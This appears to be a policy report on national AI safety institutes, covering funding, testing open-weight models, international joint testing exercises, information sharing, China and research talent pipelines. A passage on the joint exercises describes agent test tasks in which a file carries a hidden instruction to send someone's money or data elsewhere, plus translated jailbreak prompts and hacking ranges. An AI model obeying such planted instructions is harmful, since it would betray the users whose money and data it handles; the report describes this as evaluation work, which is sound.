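The German budget doesn't make clear how much the government will spend on AI. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a November article on the news site netzpolitik.org, found that only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's part of the core budget were clearly for AI. The task force's targets don't commit the government to any funding. The €250 million for "secure AI" in mobiFlip's headline is the maximum value of a contract for AI platform services, not the institute's budget.

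### Testing models that anyone can download

An institute that can't get access to closed models can start with open-weight ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which roughly matches the four to seven months AISI found for hacking. Even AISI and CAISI, the two institutes with the best access to closed models, have jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

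Any institute can download Kimi K3, study its internal workings and retrain it. Other institutes can then download the same model and check the work. Outsiders can rarely check tests of a closed model, and usually have to trust the developer or the few testers it has chosen.

The computing is affordable for a government. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, a tester needs 13 chips just to hold it, and 16 would leave some room to work. If each chip rents for €3 an hour, running 16 of them all year costs:

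16 × €3 × 8,760 hours ≈ €420,000

Long hacking tests with many agents would cost more, but even the Australian institute could afford a few setups like this.

The results would be useful to the country's defenders. A tester can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as a criminal could, and learn what help the criminal would get. A German institute could test whether the best open-weight model can break into the control software that German factories use, and warn the factories if it can.

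The four-month gap matters more when a government wants advance warning. If a test takes two months to run and publish, the report describes abilities that closed models had about six months earlier. Abilities can change a lot from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on AISI's Zero Energy range, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in. An institute limited to models at Sol's level might have told companies that a network like that was safe.

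The gap also describes only what models can do, not how well they behave. Safeguards depend on the effort each developer makes, so a test of Kimi K3's refusals wouldn't predict Claude's. Nor would a test of one model's tendency to exceed its instructions predict another's, because that tendency comes partly from each model's particular training. Many protections are also outside the model. A developer can run separate filters, watch for suspicious accounts and ban users, and nobody can study those systems by downloading another developer's model. Testing open-weight models also can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic handles incidents during training.

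A middle option for closed models already on sale is to test them as an ordinary customer. An institute could measure how the public version of ChatGPT answers medical questions in German, or how easily users can bypass its filters. It couldn't turn the filters off to measure the dangerous abilities underneath, and the company's terms of use might forbid some of the tests. This option wasn't available for Mythos at first, because Anthropic had delayed the general release.

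If Bitkom is right that developers share models with testers who can help them, an institute could eventually gain better access by doing good work on open models and publishing methods the companies want to use. But it shouldn't plan on getting that access. It also shouldn't assume that developers will always release strong open-weight models, since governments may block the most dangerous ones.

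### Surviving a change of government

One argument for an Australian institute was that it would make the country less dependent on others. In Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, written before the government agreed to create one, Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors Policy warns that countries use dependence as leverage in negotiations. A national institute gives a country some protection from this only if its own politicians keep it going.

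The American institute is usually cited as a warning. It was founded under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked soon after returning to office. The administration later renamed it and gave it a new mission that included protecting American technology from foreign regulation. The blog hey.paris concludes that Australia's institute needs a basis in law, because a body that exists at a government's discretion can lose its purpose when the government changes.

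Britain is a good reason to doubt that this is decisive. AISI has no law of its own either, and it belongs to a ministry. A Conservative government founded it, Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and a later prime minister has just given it more money. It lost part of its remit in 2025 but kept testing frontier models. The American centre also still tests models, but it has lost its original purpose, its practice of publishing research and some of its distance from the White House.

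South Korea's AI Framework Act allows the science minister to run a safety institute, and the institute continued after the presidency passed to the opposition in 2025. But the law does not stop a minister from neglecting the institute. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of a law from that of broad political support, and Britain's experience suggests that political support alone can sustain an institute for as long as the support lasts.

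A law would help most if it protected the things a hostile minister would attack first. It could give the director a fixed term, list the risks the institute must examine and let the institute publish results without a minister's approval. Wählisch recommends similar protections, including stable funding and open research priorities. No ordinary law can guarantee funding, because a later parliament can cut the budget. A right to carry unspent funds forward would at least give the institute time to finish its work and look for other support while keeping key staff.

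Germany's proposed company wouldn't provide this independence on its own. As the only shareholder, the government would appoint the director and could give instructions. Pralle and colleagues count this control as an advantage because it keeps the institute democratically accountable, but it would also let a future minister redirect the research or discourage an embarrassing report. The law that exempts the company from federal pay limits would be a good place to restrict those instructions, for example by barring ministers from changing a test result or delaying its publication.

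Writing everything into law at the start also has drawbacks, because legislation takes time and a detailed list of risks can quickly become outdated. Sadler recommended an institute partly because Australia could create one immediately, while a proposed AI law faced opposition from American technology companies. For most countries, it is probably better to found an institute by executive decision and legislate once it has some results. The risk is that an election comes before the law passes. Germany's next regular federal election is due in 2029, which leaves its government about two years to found an institute and pass a law.

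## Do many institutes achieve more than a few?

A German institute would join many existing ones. The International Network consists of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany signed the Seoul agreement that led to the network but is not itself a member. A new institute can be useful to its own ministers even if it only repeats others' work, because they will have somebody to ask. It makes AI safer for other countries only if it finds something the existing institutes would have missed or shows that one of their results is wrong.

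### What a second tester adds

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and a tester has a 30 per cent chance of missing each one. A second tester, just as good, then examines the same model. If their errors are independent, so that one tester's miss tells us nothing about the other's, the share of flaws they both miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Nine flaws remain instead of 30. But if the two testers always miss the same flaws, all 30 remain and the second tester has added nothing. Real testers probably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, then:

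share both miss = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, about 20 flaws remain, so the second tester finds about ten new ones instead of 21.

The benefit of adding testers also falls quickly. Of every 100 flaws, a third tester finds only about six more and a fourth about two, even if their errors are independent, and fewer than one is then left. On this simple model, ten general-purpose institutes would hardly be better than four.

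The case for many institutes is even harder to make when the budget is fixed. Suppose the same money could pay for one institute that misses 30 per cent of flaws or two smaller ones that each miss 50 per cent. If the smaller institutes' errors were independent, together they would miss 25 per cent, slightly less than the large one. If the correlation between their errors were above 0.2, they would miss more than the large one. Nobody has measured these numbers for real institutes, but two small teams that use the same public tests will probably miss many of the same flaws.

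An extra institute adds most when it differs from the others in method, language or expertise. For example, engineers who know power grids may notice a danger that biologists would overlook.

Repeating a test can also be worthwhile because it may reveal a mistake in the test itself. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that institutes can save time and money by dividing up research and removing duplication. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that removing all duplication could create a research "monoculture", in which everyone depends on the same untested methods. A second team should repeat a result that might delay a release or alarm a government, but ten teams don't each need to write software for running tests.

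### Three testers and one model

The International Network has run three joint exercises that show how much testers differ. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare their own methods, and their technical staff met every week.

On one test, a set of school maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, which means the test setup had caused about 60 per cent of the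 wrong answers the Singaporean team first recorded.

The second test asked questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage didn't answer. The teams deliberately used different methods. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two kept theirs simple. On a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. All three scores are valid, because they measure what the model does with different amounts of help. But if a government had set a danger threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American team's test.

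The American team also ran a general test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Native speakers and automated graders

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and the Network published the results in February 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants, and the United States contributed to the hacking tests. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

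The participants translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, producing 6,000 new prompts in ten languages. Singapore ran them all. Another language model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with the grades in several languages, especially those with less training text, such as Telugu and Farsi. It concludes that multilingual testing needs human review. This is good evidence that language skills reduce shared errors, because a dozen institutes relying on the same automated grader would all have made the same mistakes.

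It is weaker evidence for having an institute in every country. Most Telugu speakers live in India and most Farsi speakers in Iran, and neither country belongs to the Network, but the existing members evidently still found fluent reviewers.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

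In the first strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data elsewhere. In a third group, the request was careless, such as asking the agent to post a list of tweets when one contained a password. An agent passed by refusing the criminal tasks and completing the others safely.

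The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight one 23 per cent. These scores reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. With one run of 156 tasks per language, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but that lead appeared only for the larger agent.

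The results for automated graders are more useful to other testers. The better of the two graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

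Several participants improved the exercise in ways that one institute might not have. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation. France noticed that the instructions required the grader to identify the type of each task, which the testers already knew, and designed a simpler version. South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were generally safer, with one exception it couldn't explain.

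In the hacking strand, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings one at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts. A single attempt could be badly misleading, because one model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

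Results like these save later testers money by showing which settings need attention, but they can become outdated. For instance, doubling the computing budget barely helped the models of 2025, whereas AISI found in 2026 that newer agents could solve harder tasks with a larger budget.

| Results published | Participants | Models | Tasks | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and general questions in 14 languages | Scores for one model differed by up to 9.4 points |
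| February 2025 | Nine members, with American input on hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Fluent reviewers found errors in automated grades |
| July 2025 | All members except the US | Six, unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | Automated graders were often too lenient with agents |

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network changed its name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. In July 2026 members met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which is for "third-party evaluators", meaning outside organisations that test models for governments or businesses.

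Much of the advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) would have prevented the problems in the earlier exercises. The network tells testers to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, start with a small trial run, keep full records, and check a sample of automated grades against human ones. It also tells them to compare early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean that their copy of the model isn't working properly.

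The most specific advice concerns tuning, which means adjusting instructions and settings until a model performs as well as it can. Tuning on the questions used for the final score makes the model look better than it is. The Network therefore recommends looking at two to five questions first, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. They work much better for large tests, because a 200-question test might leave only 50 questions for the final score, and a result of 80 per cent on those would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

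The document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and a model's tendency to misbehave, as well as uplift studies and the interpretation of results. These are most of the subjects of AISI's important findings. A new institute could use the guidance to avoid beginner's mistakes, but it would need other help to repeat AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra.

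Members have begun to fill some of the gaps. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists companion articles from Singapore on testing whole products, Canada on what testers should disclose, and France on setting priorities with a small budget. France advises starting by asking what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. The Network plans to work on agents next.

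### Has anyone used the results?

Little public evidence suggests that any developer has changed a model because of a joint exercise. The exercises were poorly suited to prompting such changes. The first two used models that were already public, and the Network warned readers not to treat the second's results as evidence that a model was fit for release. The report on the third doesn't name the models tested, so customers can't tell which company to complain to.

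The connection with regulators is slightly stronger. The EU AI Office ran part of the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its staff gained experience they could use when checking developers' tests under the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the Network's guidance could help testers meet that standard. The Network could plausibly influence regulation this way, but this isn't yet an example of a regulator relying on its work.

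Individual members' influence on the Network is easier to see. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST. In February 2026 NIST (2026) said that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, and that CAISI would keep advocating American interests in the group. Starting from an existing draft saves time, but it also makes ten governments' agreement on a method weaker evidence for that method than ten independent judgements would be.

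The joint work closest to a release decision has been the pre-deployment testing that AISI and CAISI have run together, outside these exercises. For this kind of testing, two institutes' access to unreleased models has so far mattered more than a method shared by ten.

### What institutes can tell one another

Small institutes would benefit greatly from hearing what AISI finds in a model before it comes out, but this is the information AISI has most reason to keep to itself. Thurnherr sorts what the British and American institutes know into three groups:

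- **Share by default:** testing standards, software, definitions of an incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts, detailed methods, and test results once a model is public.
- **Keep back by default:** results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' trade secrets, and reports of break-ins at developers.

She gives two main reasons for caution. A developer that shares a model voluntarily may stop if its secrets reach ten governments, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A detailed method for drawing out a model's hacking ability would also help criminals do the same. She accepts that institutes might still share some of the third group with a few trusted allies.

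Her system protects access, but it gives other countries little advance warning. One compromise would be to tell allied cyber-defence agencies what kind of attack to prepare for, without naming the model or describing the method. The developer would lose little, and hospitals and banks could start repairing their systems.

Agreements between pairs of countries could allow closer sharing, but the recent ones are cautious. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, March 2026) covers joint research, staff exchanges and information about tests, and gives the two governments 180 days to write a work plan. But it isn't legally binding, provides no money and doesn't authorise them to share security-classified information.

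The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a similar memorandum on 8 July 2026. They will exchange information on risks and evaluations, hold regular consultations, support common standards, and work on testing tools and the risks of AI-generated content. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) quotes the Korean institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, who compares the institute to "a sherpa" and says it is not a regulator. The announcement doesn't mention a joint test, a budget or access to any developer's models. The agreement may help two modest institutes share the cost of developing methods, but neither can give the other the early access both would need to examine a new closed model.

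The number of pairwise agreements also grows quickly with membership. The Network's ten members would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 / 2) for every pair to have one. Pairwise agreements make most sense where two countries have something particular to exchange, and a shared forum takes less work for everything else.

### When every country wants its own test

Developers could face too many institutes asking for different things. If ten institutes each needed two weeks of an engineer's help with a new model, each release would take 20 weeks of an engineer's time. The company might then cooperate only with the institutes it found easiest to work with, or those in its largest markets. CSIS warns that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often too expensive, and hopes the Network can develop a common language instead.

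CSIS doesn't expect countries to accept the same level of risk. They could agree on how to measure a model's reliability and still require different scores, much as car regulators can use the same crash test and set different limits.

Efforts to agree on measurement may be split between forums. In June 2026 the standards agencies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed their own pact. *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) describes it as a bid for a greater role in international AI rules. All five countries are also in the Network. Standards agencies have experience that safety institutes lack, but the two groups will have to coordinate to avoid giving companies conflicting advice.

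Common methods also make testers more likely to miss the same things. Under the Network's guidance, testers should always score a model's answers in the same way, but they may vary how they get those answers if they want to know what the model can do. The guidance wasn't written for this problem, but if several institutes followed it, they would get comparable results while each tried its own attacks.

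### China's separate arrangements

The Network has no member from China, which produces many of the strongest open-weight models. Members can test such a model once it is public, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to ask the developer to withhold it.

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, as its counterpart to the safety institutes. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, points out that the association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a research network.

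CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it also advised the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They claim government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

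In mid-2025 CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety* reports that many observers had expected a Chinese testing institute after a 2024 Communist Party document called for an AI safety "supervision system", but that CnAISDA was more of a platform for talking to foreigners. Some of its members do test models, checking for problems that range from damaging China's national image to helping someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

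Chinese testers could be unusually valuable partners because they work in another language, come from a different research community and may have access to developers that nobody in the Network can reach. Because of political distrust, the two sides are unlikely to exchange hacking methods or unreleased models. They could more easily compare definitions of an incident or run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model, as the first three institutes did in 2024.

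In July 2026 China launched a much larger forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. The newsletter AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) lists Kenya among the founders, which would make it a member of both groups. A country that wants training and affordable AI may find the Chinese offer more attractive than a method for scoring benchmarks.

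Unofficial contacts fill a little of the gap. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026. Researchers can share ideas through such visits, but the visits don't commit either government to anything.

### A seat without a laboratory

The International AI Safety Report gives small countries a cheaper way to take part, and it includes China. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads the writing. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They included an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Chile, Rwanda and the Philippines each had a seat, although none belongs to the Network. A second edition followed in February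 2026.

The report reviews existing evidence on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how well protections work. It doesn't include new tests or recommend policies. A government can contribute by nominating one well-informed scientist, who can point out, for example, that a claim rests only on English-language tests or that the draft overlooks a study from Nairobi. To contribute to a joint exercise, a government needs people who can write tasks, run software and check hundreds of answers.

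However, one expert on a large panel has limited influence, and the panel can't discuss evidence that nobody has collected. If no one has tested a model's safeguards in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's representative can only ask for a test. The Network's language exercises suggest that a small team of fluent reviewers could run one without a national laboratory.

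## Can research communities grow outside the main hubs?

A country that wants even a small team of testers has to find people who know how to examine a model. Many of the organisations that train them are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Newcomers elsewhere can start with an online course, but they usually need a mentor and then a paid job, both of which are scarce in most countries.

### From a first course to a job

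A safety research community often begins with a reading group or an introductory course, which volunteers can run at almost no cost. People who want to do research then need supervision, so some join a programme such as MATS, which matches newcomers with experienced mentors. A shared office gives people who have finished a programme somewhere to work while they apply for grants, and gives small organisations a place to start. Established employers and regular grants let people stay in the field.

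Marius Hobbhahn went through most of these stages. Asya, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, says that someone handed him the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning, began safety research on the side with a grant in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. He then founded Apollo Research, which now employs other researchers. This took about eight years, so a government that funds its first courses today shouldn't expect many senior researchers from them before the 2030s.

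If one stage is missing, the others work less well. A city with good courses but no jobs trains people for employers elsewhere, and a new institute in a city without courses has to recruit from other employers or from abroad.

### What London had before AISI

London is the best example of a safety research community outside California, but it had a long head start. DeepMind was founded there in 2010, 13 years before AISI, and University College London (UCL), Oxford and Cambridge were already training researchers. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026), as summarised by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes how start-ups and research organisations grew up around DeepMind. BlueDot Impact, which runs popular online courses on AI safety, came out of a local group in Cambridge.

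The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office in September 2023. The government had set up its taskforce that April and turned it into AISI in November. The office has housed Apollo Research, BlueDot, part of the MATS programme and ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills safety researchers need. Trainees work in the same building as possible employers and collaborators.

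AISI could therefore hire from an existing community. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford, and it now has over 100. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that the institute "poached" talent from DeepMind and other laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust. These hires gave the government expertise, but a researcher who moves from DeepMind to AISI doesn't enlarge London's research community.

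Other organisations have opened offices or announced plans to grow in London since AISI was set up. GovAI, which researches AI governance, opened a new London office in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026) quotes the technology minister, Liz Kendall, who presented the decision as proof of Britain's leadership in safe AI.

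OpenAI already had a team in London, so the order of events doesn't show that AISI attracted it. Mediafax reports that companies also like Britain's universities and find its rules less strict than the EU's. OpenAI's London staff will be responsible for important parts of its frontier models, so the new hub will add to the development of powerful AI as well as safety research. Other governments can set up an institute like AISI, but they can't quickly build the pool of people it hired from, which DeepMind had trained and attracted over 13 years.

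### British grants for researchers abroad

AISI also funds outside research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists grants of up to £1 million per project, £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits and investment for start-ups. The grants were large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of this research, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

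By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, fewer than one in 13 applications. If all the money goes to these projects, they will receive an average of £450,000 each.

The winners include people from outside computer science. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT will apply the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems. Among other questions, they will ask how a system's ability to remember or deliberately forget could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building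 a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

AISI picked these three projects to illustrate the fund's range, and none of them requires researchers to move to London. This helps enlarge the field, because an economist can keep a post at Yale and still work on alignment. But the winners are much more geographically concentrated than the applicants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the 60 projects are in eight countries. The money may simply have gone to the best proposals, but people at established universities also have more practice at writing them.

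AISI tried to reduce that advantage by helping shortlisted applicants with their plans. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes four weeks of work with a research sponsor before the final application. But AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A three-person organisation in a new hub may not have the cash to cover a few months of salaries while it waits, as a university can.

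The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI later closed applications and announced on *The Alignment Project* website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract is about to end can't plan around a fund whose next round is uncertain. AISI could measure how much the fund enlarges the field by counting the grantees who had never worked on alignment before and checking how many still do when their grants end.

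### Money and computing from companies

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's funding, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that no single organisation will solve the hardest problems and that independent teams should test different approaches. But AISI, which runs the project, also examines OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and if it wants the grant programme to continue, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

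Keeping donors out of project selection helps. AISI oversees the selection, and OpenAI has said that its contribution won't influence which projects are chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This protects individual applications better than it protects the fund, because a company can decline to give again.

Developers have paid for outside research before. In late 2023, they and several charities set up the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto among the fund's recipients, along with SecureBio, one of the groups that examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety work.

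Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a much larger offer. On 14 October 2026 it promised British researchers computing power worth $50 million a year for five years, all for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia says most of it will go to the wider research community and the rest to Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and UCL. At $3 per chip per hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year, enough for experiments that few universities could afford. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* calls the gift a vote of confidence in Britain.

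Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thinks Nvidia's gift strengthens Britain's position but could also influence how researchers judge safety. He worries that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools may produce tests that suit those tools (quoted in Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). He wants the government to insist on open publication and to tie the work to Britain's own plans for evaluating AI. Chris Beauchamp of the trading company IG is more favourable. He sees the gift as a commitment to safety that also earns Nvidia goodwill with governments.

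Many AI researchers already use Nvidia's chips, so the gift probably adds little to their technical dependence. It may have more effect on what they study. Universities can't pay staff with computing power, and this gift is reserved for work on agents, so a university that wants to use it has to find the staff and may move them from other subjects. If Nvidia doesn't renew the offer after five years, researchers will also have to find other computing power or shrink their experiments. Open publication would let others check the tests, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

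The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on companies more directly. It is meant to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026) reports £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. At face value, the credits could make up two-thirds of the initial resources, though honouring them probably costs the companies less.

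If the laboratory builds its methods around these models, it may struggle to continue without them. The American licensing order of June 2026 showed how quickly access can end. The government's answer lies partly in how the laboratory is organised. *Great Britain*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, reprints a statement describing an independent non-profit that will seek charitable as well as public money and also work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research. Having several suppliers protects the laboratory if one leaves, but most are American and could face the same US order.

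Company support is easier to defend here than in safety testing, because the laboratory's job is to detect pathogens, not to judge whether OpenAI's latest model is safe. But the wider relationship between the government and the developers is very close. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the laboratory from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI. It also describes Britain's ambition to be an "honest broker" on AI. Given that ambition, the government would be wise to publish the terms of every company contribution, including what happens if the company withdraws.

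### New groups in Europe

Few European cities can expect gifts like these. Most groups on the continent start with volunteers, and their organisers have proposed several ways to connect them. One plan, from Zurich, begins with city groups that meet in person. The successful ones would grow into national organisations, which know the local language, universities and ministries. These would eventually form a European network that could fund groups in countries without any. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, already funds student groups in a similar way, giving each about $1,000 a year.

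Existing groups have developed in different ways. Volunteers founded AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 and ran national courses online before building up meetings in Sofia. In France, students at four elite universities created EffiSciences, which later produced CeSIA, a national centre for AI safety. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) offers organisers advice and monthly calls. Its activity is modest compared with that of the network proposed in the Zurich plan, mainly because it has little money and few strong national organisations to connect.

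A more aggressive proposal is to send experienced founders to cities without a safety group. Each founder would spend three to six months helping a local leader set up courses, events and an organisation, and would keep advising the leader after leaving. People from elsewhere have already helped found hubs in Singapore and Lisbon this way. Suggested next cities include Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta. A sceptic replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, so it would be better to give more support to people who already live in these cities.

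The plan's target is for each new city to get at least five people into further training or safety jobs, wherever those are. A hub could meet that target even if all five moved to London. If the purpose is to build a lasting local community, the organisers should also count how many people are still working in the country two years later.

### Local courses and BlueDot

Organisers who want to start a local course often hear that they should send people to BlueDot instead. BlueDot had about 2,500 participants in 2024, far more than any city group could manage, and its teachers and materials improve with each round. A researcher who agrees points out that alignment is the same problem in Warsaw as in London, so there is no need to copy a good organisation in every city. New organisers could work on something nobody else is doing.

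Defenders of local courses reply that BlueDot can't take everyone. In March 2025 it accepted 47 per cent of applicants to its 12-week governance course and 28 per cent of those to its alignment course. Local groups can take some of the people it turns away, including those who missed a deadline or write poor applications. Local courses can also be very cheap to run. AIS Collab, a volunteer service that helps groups run courses, has served about 400 participants for little more than the price of a video-call subscription, not counting the volunteers' time.

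A local group also does things that an online course can't easily. Two of the founders of Timaeus, a safety research organisation, met at a conference in London and began working together at a shared office in Amsterdam. Running a group also teaches management skills, which the field needs. BlueDot itself began as a local project, and one of its staff has welcomed competitors and described it as a six-person team doing one narrow thing.

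Much of the disagreement disappears if a local group uses BlueDot's reading list and adds meetings, advice and introductions. Writing a new syllabus in every city would be a waste, but someone local can tell members things a syllabus doesn't cover, such as which Brussels office is hiring. A group run by inexperienced students may still put off a senior engineer, whom BlueDot would probably serve better.

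### What happens to the people they train

The largest set of outcome data comes from Asya's team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work related to AI. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. For sixty per cent, at least one of their four main influences was a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were the most common answer, with 82 mentions, while only five people named the online AI safety course that BlueDot was then developing.

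These answers suggest that in-person groups mattered to many people who entered the field, but they don't show that a university group is 16 times as effective as the online course. The groups had reached far more people than the course by 2023. Many of the groups were about effective altruism in general, and some of the safety groups taught from the course's materials. BlueDot has also grown a lot since then.

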